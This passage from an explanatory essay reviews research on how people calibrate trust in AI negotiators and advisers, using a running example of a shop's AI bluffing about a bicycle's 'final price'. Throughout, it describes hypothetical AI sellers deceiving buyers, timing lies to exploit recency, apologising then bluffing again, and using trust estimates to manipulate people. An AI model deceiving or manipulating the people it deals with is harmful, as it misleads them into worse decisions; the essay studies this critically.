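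Two of the researchers behind that argument, Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, had already helped run a large competition between AI negotiators. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report that 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained over a chair, a flat and a job. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.2, so the differences between agents came mainly from the instructions. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that the later published version covers more than 180,000.

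Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmer agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also earned more points in the negotiations that covered several issues, but only because they reached agreement more often. When they reached a deal, they took less for themselves, while dominant agents took more.

People chose their agents' instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully they had been prepared. The counterparts that rated them were also AI agents. In a separate part of the competition, people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately with the AI ratings (0.54), so people could still react quite differently from AI counterparts.

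The agent with the best overall results was instructed to analyse both sides' priorities and plan its strategy before bargaining, and to keep this reasoning from its counterpart. It left a better impression than 97 percent of the agents and claimed more value than 93 percent of them. Its counterparts may well have got good deals too, because it was excellent at finding trades that helped both sides, but they couldn't have told from its pleasant manner how much value it was keeping for itself.

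Good impressions also counted towards the competition's results, so entrants had a reason to write friendly agents. Companies have a similar reason if friendliness closes deals, and MIT Sloan (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among those already using AI to negotiate with suppliers. A fair shop and a bluffing shop would both want a patient, polite AI, so a buyer can't use the AI's manners to tell them apart.

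A shop assistant who stays patient through an hour of insults shows some self-control, because it takes effort. An AI negotiator stays patient without effort, and would be just as patient with the hundredth customer as with the first. Its steadiness suggests only that nobody has changed its instructions about tone, and the shop can rewrite its instructions about final prices separately.

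## How does trust change with experience, and when is it too high or too low?

When a buyer deals with the same shop's AI for months, each offer she sees and each statement she manages to check can raise or lower her trust a little. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from people working with machines and AI advisers that had no reason to mislead them, so it applies only by analogy to an AI negotiating for the other side.

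### A fault does most harm at first

Researchers have measured trust run by run since a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). People operated a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 runs over three days and rated their trust after each run. A pump failed to respond accurately on the 26th and 40th runs. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply after each fault, and then recovered.

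Lee and Moray built a time-series model that predicts trust after each run from three things: trust after the previous run, the plant's output, and whether a fault occurred. A simplified version is

*T*(*t*) = *a* + *φT*(*t* − 1) + *bP*(*t*) − *cF*(*t*)

*T* is trust, *P* is output, and *F* is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier trust that carries over to the next run. If *c* is 20 and *φ* is 0.7, a fault immediately lowers trust by 20 points. Trust is still 14 points below where it would otherwise have been after one run, about 10 points below after two, and about 7 after three. After ten runs, the difference is less than 1 point.

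What people do depends on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the machine. In Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a time-series model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 61 and 87 percent of the variation in their use of automatic controllers. A buyer who knows bicycle prices well might similarly ignore an AI's "final price" that a less confident buyer would accept, even if both trust the AI equally.

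It makes sense to trust a pump again if it failed once and now works. There is less reason to trust a seller again after a false "final price" if the shop hasn't changed the instruction that produced it. If honest sellers never bluff, a single proven bluff shows that this seller isn't honest, and later true statements can't change that. Under the counting rule for statements, however, the estimate can recover. After nine true statements and then a false one, it takes ten more true ones to bring the estimate back to 0.91, its value before the lie.

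### One wrong answer cancels nearly three right ones

Lee and Moray's operators saw only two faults. Yang and colleagues studied trust in an automated aid that was wrong more often. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then gave them 40 memory tests in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. In each test, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

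The table gives the average change in trust after each combination of events. It leaves out two combinations that hardly ever occurred.

| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

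On these averages, one piece of wrong advice cancels the trust gained from nearly three pieces of right advice. Even a perfectly calibrated person would show this imbalance, though people often describe it as a bias against machines that make mistakes. Suppose she correctly believes that an aid is right 80 percent of the time. Successes will then be four times as common as failures, so each failure has to lower her estimate four times as much as each success raises it. If the steps were equal, her trust would keep climbing even though the aid wasn't improving. The ratio is 2.3 to 1 for an aid that is right 70 percent of the time and 9 to 1 for one that is right 90 percent of the time.

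A better sign of bias is that trust in the aid fell more after the same mistake when people's final answer was wrong (5.0 points) than when they ignored the bad advice and answered correctly (3.7 points). By analogy, a buyer who finds out that she paid 480 because of a bluff may lose more trust than one who saw through the same bluff and paid 450, although both have learned the same thing about the AI.

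Good advice also increased people's trust more when their own first choice had been wrong. That is easier to defend, since advice that corrects a mistake is more useful than advice that repeats what someone already thought. But a shop's AI could benefit from this by telling inexperienced buyers a few true things they didn't know, then bluffing about the price.

An apology can restore some trust without new evidence of reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot that delivered construction materials started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. It recovered to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised. A shop could easily program its AI to apologise for falsely calling a price final and then do it again.

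In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about chatbots that make things up, 49 percent of participants said that encountering made-up answers hadn't changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Unchanged trust can be appropriate, because someone who already expects a chatbot to be wrong one time in five has no reason to trust it less when it is wrong that often. Some of the participants who reported a significant loss hadn't known that chatbots make things up until the survey showed them an example.

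### When the mistake comes last

If the effect of an error fades, people who see one early should end up more trusting than people who see the same error late. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 364 people. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images.

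Most participants saw the AI make one mistake, always flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild and came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between. The other participants saw no mistakes. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5, but only once, at the end.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups with severe mistakes and 3.27 in those with mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. A mild mistake in the same position left trust at 3.35, so lateness alone did little to reduce trust. In the military version, a late severe mistake lowered trust by about 0.85 compared with no mistake. The social media version showed no significant differences.

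The experiment split 364 people into 16 groups of about 23, so these results are less precise than the total suggests. Two of the social media groups saw no mistakes and should have given similar ratings, but their ratings differed by about 0.27, more than the overall difference between severe and mild mistakes. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups without mistakes, the evidence that severity matters more at the end fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

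Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest events. If a classifier stays the same, one mistake in 14 is equally informative wherever it comes, but a shop may have changed its AI's instructions, so the AI's recent behaviour deserves more weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the counting rule gives an estimate of 0.87 if the one false statement in 14 comes first and 0.79 if it comes last. People who react strongly to a late lie may therefore be sensible.

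Freel and colleagues warn that designers could still exploit the effect by arranging an AI's outputs so that the best ones come last. For example, a shop's AI might bluff about the price early on and then give accurate answers about delivery and repairs for the rest of the conversation.

### Scoring a buyer on 100 statements

To tell whether trust was too high or too low, a researcher has to compare what a person believed with what was true, and none of these ratings does that. Suppose an AI seller says "this is my final price" 100 times, and 60 of the statements are true. A buyer believes 54 of the true statements and 26 of the 40 false ones.

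Her under-reliance rate, the share of true statements she rejected, is 10 percent (6 of 60). Her over-reliance rate, the share of false statements she believed, is 65 percent (26 of 40). *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring the complementary rates, which are how often people accept correct output (90 percent for her) and how often they catch incorrect output (35 percent).

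A second buyer believes 36 of the 60 true statements and 24 of the 40 false ones. She believes 60 statements and 60 are true, so her trust looks calibrated on average. But she believes 60 percent of each kind, so she can't tell true statements from false ones and, in Lee and See's terms, has no resolution.

In the earlier example, the buyer can pay a "final price" of 480 or hold out for 450, which works only if the seller is bluffing. If she believes a bluff, she pays 30 more than she had to, and if she rejects a true statement, she loses the 40 she would have gained by buying at 480.

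| Buyer | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct judgements | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 10% | 65% | 68 | 1,020 |
| Second buyer | 40% | 60% | 52 | 1,680 |
| Believes everything | 0% | 100% | 60 | 1,200 |
| Believes nothing | 100% | 0% | 40 | 2,400 |

The second buyer's average trust is exactly right, but she does worse than someone who believes everything. The first buyer trusts too much on average but loses the least, because she can sometimes spot a bluff.

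### How often did the AI change her mind?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, eight of which recorded how often people agreed with the AI. The first buyer agreed with the seller 80 times and the second 60 times, but those counts alone don't show which buyer judged the seller better.

Agreement has another problem, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. If someone already held the AI's view, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the AI. In many studies, researchers therefore ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice, then calculate two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

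Suppose the first buyer writes down, before each "final price" statement, whether she thinks the shop could go lower. The statement is true 60 times. She already thought the price was final in 40 of those cases. In the other 20 she expected a lower price, and the statement changed her mind in 14. Her relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent.

In 30 of the 40 cases where the statement is false, she had correctly expected a lower price. She sticks to that view in 14 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 47 percent, and gives it up in the other 16. In the remaining 10 false cases, she wrongly thought the price was final from the start. She therefore believes 80 statements, as before, but only 30 of them changed her mind, and 16 of those changes were for the worse. Listening to the seller made her judgement slightly worse, which the agreement rate of 80 percent does not show.

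### Trivia players who trusted too late and too early

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both kinds of error in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced human players teamed up with AI agents. For one type of question, an AI teammate could answer without anyone seeing its answer first, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. The players could prevent this by muting the AI for the rest of the game.

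Muting an AI helped eight of the nine teams, but in hindsight only 9 percent of their muting decisions came at the best moment. They muted an AI too late in 73 percent of cases, which is over-reliance, and too early in 18 percent, which is under-reliance. When they muted too early, they were further off, by about ten questions on average in a 20-question game.

For the other type of question, a team first gave its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and made a final choice. Gor and colleagues report that in these 1,440 decisions, teams missed 3.9 percent of the chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7 percent of the time. The 3.9 percent figure is a little uncertain, because Gor and colleagues also report that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4 percent of the time, which would leave 5.6 percent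 missed.

In some situations, the results were much worse than the low averages suggest. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10 percent of the time. A buyer might make a similar mistake if two shops' AIs both tell her that 480 is the going rate, especially if the shops use the same model.

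The same players over-relied more often when deciding whether to mute an AI, and under-relied more often when deciding whether to adopt its answer. A tendency to leave things as they are could explain both. Hesitation counted as over-reliance in the first decision, because an AI stayed active unless the team muted it, and as under-reliance in the second, because the team's own answer stood unless they replaced it. A bicycle buyer with the same tendency would look too trusting if she normally pays the asking price, and too suspicious if she normally walks away.

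### No credit for catching a mistake

An AI can be right without gaining trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the groups, the adviser didn't notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. Either the adviser found the error later in a rule book, or an AI assistant found it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

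The adviser's mistake reduced trust in the adviser even when an AI caught it. Without an AI, average trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. People who watched the AI catch the mistake didn't trust the AI significantly more than people who watched it check a schedule with no mistake.

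This experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little, because the AI was always right when it stepped in and participants had no chance to reject its corrections. A single correction is fairly weak evidence about an AI's general reliability, so giving it little credit may have been reasonable.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people kept holding the adviser responsible because the adviser was the one they dealt with. If so, a buyer who catches a shop's AI bluffing might blame the AI and go on trusting the shop, even though the shop wrote the AI's instructions. But the experiment involved a human adviser with an AI in the background, and nobody seems to have tested the reverse.

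### Why reviews disagree about the commoner error

Gor and colleagues cite a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025), which found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance across studies of people and AI, although this depended heavily on the context. They also cite field studies that found both problems. Judges often ignored useful bail recommendations, while doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong ones.

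Researchers measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance, so counting published findings could easily give the wrong impression of how common each error is. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

Whether trust looks too high or too low also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose someone believes 80 percent of an AI's statements at random. If 95 out of 100 are true, she will on average reject 19 true statements and believe 4 false ones, so under-reliance looks like the main problem. If only 40 are true, she will on average reject 8 true statements and believe 48 false ones. Over-reliance then looks like the main problem, even though she is no more gullible than before, because the AI makes far more false statements.

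An AI can deserve deference on some questions but not on others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared an AI with human raters at judging whether 1,918 sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right on about 87.7 percent of them and the human majority on about 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Always deferring to the AI would have improved people's results overall but worsened them on those 280 sentences.

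Raees and Papangelis also report that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task gets harder, and that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth a lot to them. The bicycle buyer would therefore be more careful about a "final price" of 480 than about a claim that the bell costs 5, and more careful when buying a bicycle than when buying a complicated service contract that she doesn't understand.

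### An AI whose honesty depends on yours

Benk and Sokol object to calibrated trust by distinguishing "small-world" problems, where a person knows the options and possible outcomes, from "large-world" ones, where she doesn't. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI for the shorter of two paths. The AI answers correctly and she follows its advice, but the path has no shelter, a storm comes, and she slips and hurts her head. Her trust in the AI was well calibrated, but that didn't help her ask the right question. The bicycle buyer could likewise judge every statement about price correctly and still buy a bicycle that is too big for her.

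They argue that the standard for judging trust can also shift, because an AI can change what a person wants. They are writing about decision aids, but the danger is greater with an agent that has its own aims. A shop's AI might persuade the buyer that she needs a faster bicycle, and then offer her an honest price for it.

Errors are also harder to interpret when an agent represents someone else. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, discuss AI "twins" that answer for absent colleagues. When a twin's answer seems wrong, a colleague can't reliably tell whether the twin lacked knowledge, the twin misrepresented how the person thinks, or the underlying model made an error. Similarly, a buyer who hears a strange claim from a shop's AI can't be sure whether it reflects the shop's policy, outdated stock information, or a mistake by the model, and each would justify a different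 change in her trust.

The best reply is to judge people by their decisions rather than by agreement. Statistical decision theory does this by comparing a person's results with the best results anyone could have achieved with the same information. The table of losses for the four buyers is a simple version, but it compares them with someone who knows the truth. Benk and Sokol answer that such methods work only when the problem is already settled, which is largely true of haggling over one price but often not of negotiating over many issues.

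Even in simple haggling, a shop can have its AI bluff more often if buyers believe it, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because its operator trusts it. Good calibration among buyers limits how much the shop can bluff, but it doesn't make the shop honest. In the example with the 480 price, a buyer who can't tell bluffs from true statements should accept as long as at least 43 percent of the statements are true. A shop with 60 true statements to make could therefore add up to 80 false ones before buyers did better by holding out. If only 40 of its statements were false at first, it could double the number of bluffs and well-calibrated buyers would still pay.

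### The bluffs a buyer never discovers

Some findings from research on advice and automation probably apply to a negotiating counterpart. A buyer who catches an AI in a false statement should immediately lose more trust in it than a true statement would have added, and serious lies should reduce trust more than trivial ones. Evidence that negotiators reject good offers from people they know have lied is consistent with these predictions.

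It is less clear whether the drop fades as quickly, since none of these experiments included an AI with a motive to lie. Someone who believes that a pump broke down by accident can start trusting it again once it works, but a customer who believes that a shopkeeper chose to deceive her has less reason to trust him again.

The error rates from the trivia tournaments shouldn't carry over to negotiation. Players wanted the right answer and their AI teammates were built to provide it, whereas a buyer knows that the shop's AI is built to get her to pay more. That could make her more suspicious and increase under-reliance, but an AI built to persuade her could also increase over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that existing studies of language models mostly ask people to judge whether a factual statement is true, but a buyer has to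 judge a price, which can't be true or false.

Feedback is also much poorer in a real negotiation. Yang and colleagues' participants learned after every test whether their final answer was right, while a buyer can find out whether a "final price" is really final only by refusing it.

This gives her a distorted picture of the AI. The first buyer in the example believed 80 statements and paid, so she tested only the other 20, of which 6 were true and 14 were false. The seller is honest 60 percent of the time, but she will estimate 86 percent if she counts every untested statement as true, or 30 percent if she counts only the statements she tested.

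## What helps people judge an AI negotiator better?

A buyer who can test only a few of an AI's claims may want help, such as software that tracks the AI's offers, a warning, or a list of its past deals. Such an aid is worth having if it improves her decisions, but it can move her trust in the right direction and still leave her worse off.

The buyer who heard 100 "final price" statements believed 54 of the 60 true ones and 26 of the 40 false ones, and lost 1,020. Suppose a general warning makes her reject a quarter of the statements she would have believed. She now believes 60 of the 100 statements, the same number as are true, so her average trust is exactly right. But her losses rise to about 1,365 because she turns down more honest offers. If another aid instead helps her catch ten more bluffs and changes nothing else, she still trusts too much on average, but her losses fall to 720.

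Researchers have tested showing people several of a model's answers and having agents explain their strategy. These experiments mostly measured trust ratings, so they can't show whether those aids improve decisions. A few newer experiments measured results.

### A display of the AI's likely limits

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people negotiate a rental as tenants, with GPT-4 as the landlord. They negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues, such as the rent, pets and parking, and each issue had seven options. Each side had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. GPT-4 had instructions to maximise its own points, and the tenants could earn a bonus of up to $30.

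One issue was which utilities the rent would include. The most generous option gave the tenant 110 points and the landlord 20. The next most generous gave the tenant 100 and the landlord 35, which is 5 more in total, but neither side could see this from its own table. Three issues allow 343 possible deals, and seven allow 823,543.

Each person did four negotiations without help and then four with a display, a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. Green squares marked options that the AI seemed likely to accept and that were worth enough to the tenant. A bar showed how far the range of likely deals had narrowed and which side they favoured.

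The software starts by giving all seven options on an issue the same probability. After each offer from the AI, it multiplies each option's probability by three factors:

- *Closeness* is 0.8 for the option the AI has just proposed (less if its offers have been erratic), 0.4 for the options next to it and 0.1 for the rest.
- *Range* is 1 for options within the range of the AI's offers so far. For options outside it, the factor is 1 minus a confidence score, which is higher when the offers are close together.
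- *Consistency* is higher when the AI's offers have been steady.

It then scales the seven results so that they add up to 1.

In the paper's worked example, the AI has switched between "all utilities" and "all utilities plus cleaning" for five rounds. Because these offers are so close together, the confidence score is 0.92, and the software multiplies the probability of every option outside that range by 0.08. After the AI offers "all utilities plus cleaning" again, that option has a probability of 52 percent, "all utilities" has about 45 percent, and the other five options share the remaining 3 percent. The example gives both of the AI's recent offers the full 0.8 for closeness, but applying the published formula strictly would give them probabilities of about 68 and 30 percent.

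The consistency factor is the same for all seven options, so it cancels out when the software scales the results, although Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe it as a "trust meter" that gives a consistent AI more influence. Consistency still matters through the other two factors and through the colours, which are stronger when the AI has been consistent.

The display therefore treats the range of the AI's offers as the range of what it would accept. Suppose the shop's AI asks 500 for the bicycle three times. The confidence score is then 1, and the probability of every other price falls to zero, although the shop would take 380. Multiplication can't raise a probability from zero, so if the AI later offered 470, the probability of that price would still be zero. A safeguard could prevent the zeros, but a shop could still make the display misleading by having its AI repeat a high price.

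Despite this weakness, the tenants did better with the display. Their deals came closer to the best joint outcomes, in which neither side could gain without the other losing (see the last column of the table).

| Issues | Tenant's result without the display | Tenant's result with the display | Points closer to the best joint outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | Starting point | 0.09 |
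| 3 | No significant change | No significant change | 5.50 |
| 5 | Fell by about 1.1 standard deviations | No significant change | 8.94 |
| 7 | Fell by about another 1.0 | No significant change | 12.4 |

Negotiating took more effort as the number of issues rose. The display reduced the mental demand, effort and frustration that people reported, with the greatest benefit at five and seven issues. When there were more issues, it also helped people finish in fewer rounds, return to earlier proposals less often and start typing their replies sooner. The paper contradicts itself on whether conversations became shorter or longer. It also reports that people felt more confident, but its table gives identical statistics for confidence and time pressure, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

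The main weakness is that everyone negotiated without the display first. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people can't forget what a display has taught them. But by the time the tenants saw it, they had practised four times against the same AI. Practice may help most when a task is hard, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. A second group that negotiated eight times without the display would have shown whether practice alone produces that pattern.

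This is direct evidence about people bargaining with an AI, though the researchers left deceptive agents for future work. A buyer could run the display herself without the shop's cooperation, because it needs only the offers and her own preferences.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Software can also suggest an offer to the buyer or make one for her. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help with 243 people, who bargained in groups of three in a chip-trading game like the one described earlier. Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help available in each, in random order. All three kinds used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people could decline its help on any turn.

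The table compares each group's share of the possible gains with the 53.7 percent that groups without AI had achieved in an earlier experiment.

| Help | What it did | People who would choose it again | Difference in group gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended a move, which the user could change | 107 | +0.6 |
| Coach | Commented on the move the user had planned | 37 | +2.6 |
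| Delegate | Moved for the user, who couldn't veto it | 47 | +8.4 |

The other 52 people preferred no AI at all. The most popular kind of help did the least for results, and the delegate did the most. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.03 before correcting for three comparisons and 0.10 after.

One reason for the difference may be that people filtered out good advice. They sent the adviser's offers unchanged 71 percent of the time. With the coach, they kept their own planned offer 70 percent of the time and their planned reply to someone else's offer 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended something else. The delegate's larger, more uneven trades went through unedited.

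Those trades also seem to have helped the people who received them. In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make an offer gained 21.8 percent of the possible total, compared with 20.1 percent for those who did and 17.9 percent for players without AI. The advantage for non-users could be due to chance, and it wouldn't carry over to haggling over a single price, where the surplus is fixed.

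Zhu, Thain and colleagues didn't tell participants that the model played better than people, so it was reasonable for many to keep control. The model's advantage was also modest, since all-AI groups achieved 59.5 percent. Participants who already trusted AI more used its help somewhat more. None of them had to judge an AI working for the other side.

A buyer with her own agent has to judge that agent as well as the seller's. In a marketplace for its staff, Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 got objectively better outcomes than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. Participants were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service, which is a reason not to judge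 an agent by its users' satisfaction.

In the tests in *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900. An agent that overspends like this could cost the bicycle buyer more than the shop's bluff would.

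### Telling people what a model gets wrong

A shop could warn buyers about its AI's weaknesses, but the evidence on such warnings, which comes from AI that gives advice, isn't very encouraging.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 people in the United Kingdom saw an AI's assessments of whether skin lesions were melanomas. One group saw no examples beforehand. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then judged 15 cases, rating their trust in each prediction and estimating its accuracy, and the best estimates earned a bonus.

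Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these judgements and the AI's actual performance. Learning about the AI's limitations had a small, inconsistent effect on calibration, which appeared mainly in comparison with the group that saw no examples. It made no difference whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, but people had little chance to learn because they didn't know the correct diagnoses.

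The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand from the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their trust in the predictions was. The introduction explained only another 3 percent. But calibration is the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, and that performance differed between the sets, so the set would have explained some of the variation even if people had ignored the cases. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the introduction another 5.4 percent.

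A constant reminder may work better than a single introduction. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's answers. A permanent disclaimer helped people decide when to rely on the model on logic questions, without slowing them down significantly. Highlighting words with high model uncertainty and removing direct answers each only reduced over-reliance, and both slowed people down. People generally gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model.

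*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from the same 400-participant experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Most of the results fit that conclusion, though the disclaimer did help with the logic questions.

A useful disclosure about an AI negotiator would be specific, such as "this AI may call a price final when it isn't". The shop has a strong incentive not to display that. If a law required a warning, the shop might prefer one that applies to any AI, such as "AI can make mistakes", which wouldn't help a buyer judge the price she is offered.

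### Warnings and help that depend on trust

Software could instead warn people only when they seem to trust an AI too much. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi built a testbed for this, which they describe in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026). After each exchange with a chatbot, it calculates

gap = *H* − *M*

*H* is the person's estimated trust and *M* is the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If *H* − *M* is above a threshold, the person counts as over-trusting and sees the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If it is below minus the threshold, the person instead sees a message that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

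Fifteen people used the testbed for 144 steps in all, but the study couldn't show whether it improved their decisions. A researcher secretly added faults and corrections and entered the judgements that determined *M*. The estimate of trust depended mostly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, so it came closer to measuring reliance.

The gap between *M* and people's estimated trust was often misleading. *M* started at 0.925, the model's score on a general knowledge test, while estimated trust started between 0.54 and 0.75. So everyone counted as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions. In one legal session, a fault lowered *M* to 0.49 while the participant's estimated trust was still 0.88, but she hadn't seen the faulty answer yet. Her estimated trust fell to 0.65 once she had.

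The gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, so people would have seen a message on most steps. When the over-trust warning appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap all six times the researchers tried it with an over-trusting person, but only by raising *M*, regardless of what the person thought.

Even a perfect estimate of the gap would miss some of the worst judgement. The buyer who believed 60 percent of both the true and the false statements lost 1,680, but she would see no warning because her gap would be zero. The buyer who lost only 1,020 would see a warning because of a gap of 0.2.

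The shop is also the only party in the negotiation that knows its real limit, so it would be the obvious source for *M*. If the shop overstated *M*, the software would reassure buyers who were right to be suspicious.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested a related idea and did measure decisions. Some people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher.

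The software gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. In a test with 60 people and a real language model, this raised the accuracy of final answers at those moments from 58 to 68 percent. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56 to 42 percent, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65 to 44 percent. In earlier tests with a simulated AI, always giving explanations worked less well. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, but telling distrustful people that "the AI is thinking" didn't help.

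The bicycle buyer might have reason to doubt the AI's claim if a similar bicycle sold for 430 last week. Her own software could look that up, whereas the shop has no incentive to have its AI mention it. The shop might be more interested in the other half of the method, which identifies distrustful people and gives them reasons to accept. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people. Such estimates are still fairly poor, since their best method for inferring trust from the interaction alone had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. A buyer can therefore protect herself to some extent by not telling the shop's AI how much she trusts it.

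### What an offer history should contain

A shop that shows buyers an agent's past prices can mislead them by leaving some out, even if every price shown is correct. Seller B's five prices were 440, 560, 470, 530 and 500. If the shop publishes only the last three, B looks steadier because the standard deviation falls from 47 to 30, but the average is still 500, so a buyer who checks it will find nothing wrong. If the shop publishes only 440 and 470, B looks cheaper as well.

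The entries also have to be comparable, so a useful history would give the bicycle's model and condition, the date, and extras such as delivery. It would also include both sides' offers in the order they were made, because an AI that responds to each buyer's concessions can charge different prices under the same rule.

A history of an AI negotiator's statements must include negotiations that ended without a sale. Suppose a shop's AI has called a price final 100 times, and 60 of these statements were true. Buyers accept the price 80 percent of the time, whether the statement is true or false. When a buyer refuses, the shop lowers the price if it was bluffing and otherwise lets her leave.

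| What happened | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer paid the "final price" | 48 | 32 |
| The buyer refused and left | 12 | 0 |
| The buyer refused and got a lower price | 0 | 8 |

In 80 of the 88 completed sales, the buyer paid the stated price, so a list of those sales would make the AI seem truthful 91 percent of the time. A sceptical reader who looked only at sales where the buyer had first refused would find eight bluffs in eight cases and conclude that the AI always lies. The correct figure is 60 percent, which can be found only by counting all 20 refusals, including the 12 where the buyer left.

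Twenty refusals are still a small sample, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. The buyer should pay 480 if it is above 43 percent. Most of the range is, so this history would favour paying but not quite settle the matter. If the shop sometimes let customers leave to protect a bluff, the refusals would overstate the true figure.

The history should also show how much money was at stake each time, since a good record when selling bells may not predict how the AI behaves when selling bicycles. It should mark every change to the model or its instructions. If the AI made 190 true statements before a change and 10 after it, the counting rule gives a 99.5 percent chance that the next one is true, but 92 percent if we count only the statements since the change. The shop could publish the dates of changes to its instructions while keeping the instructions secret.

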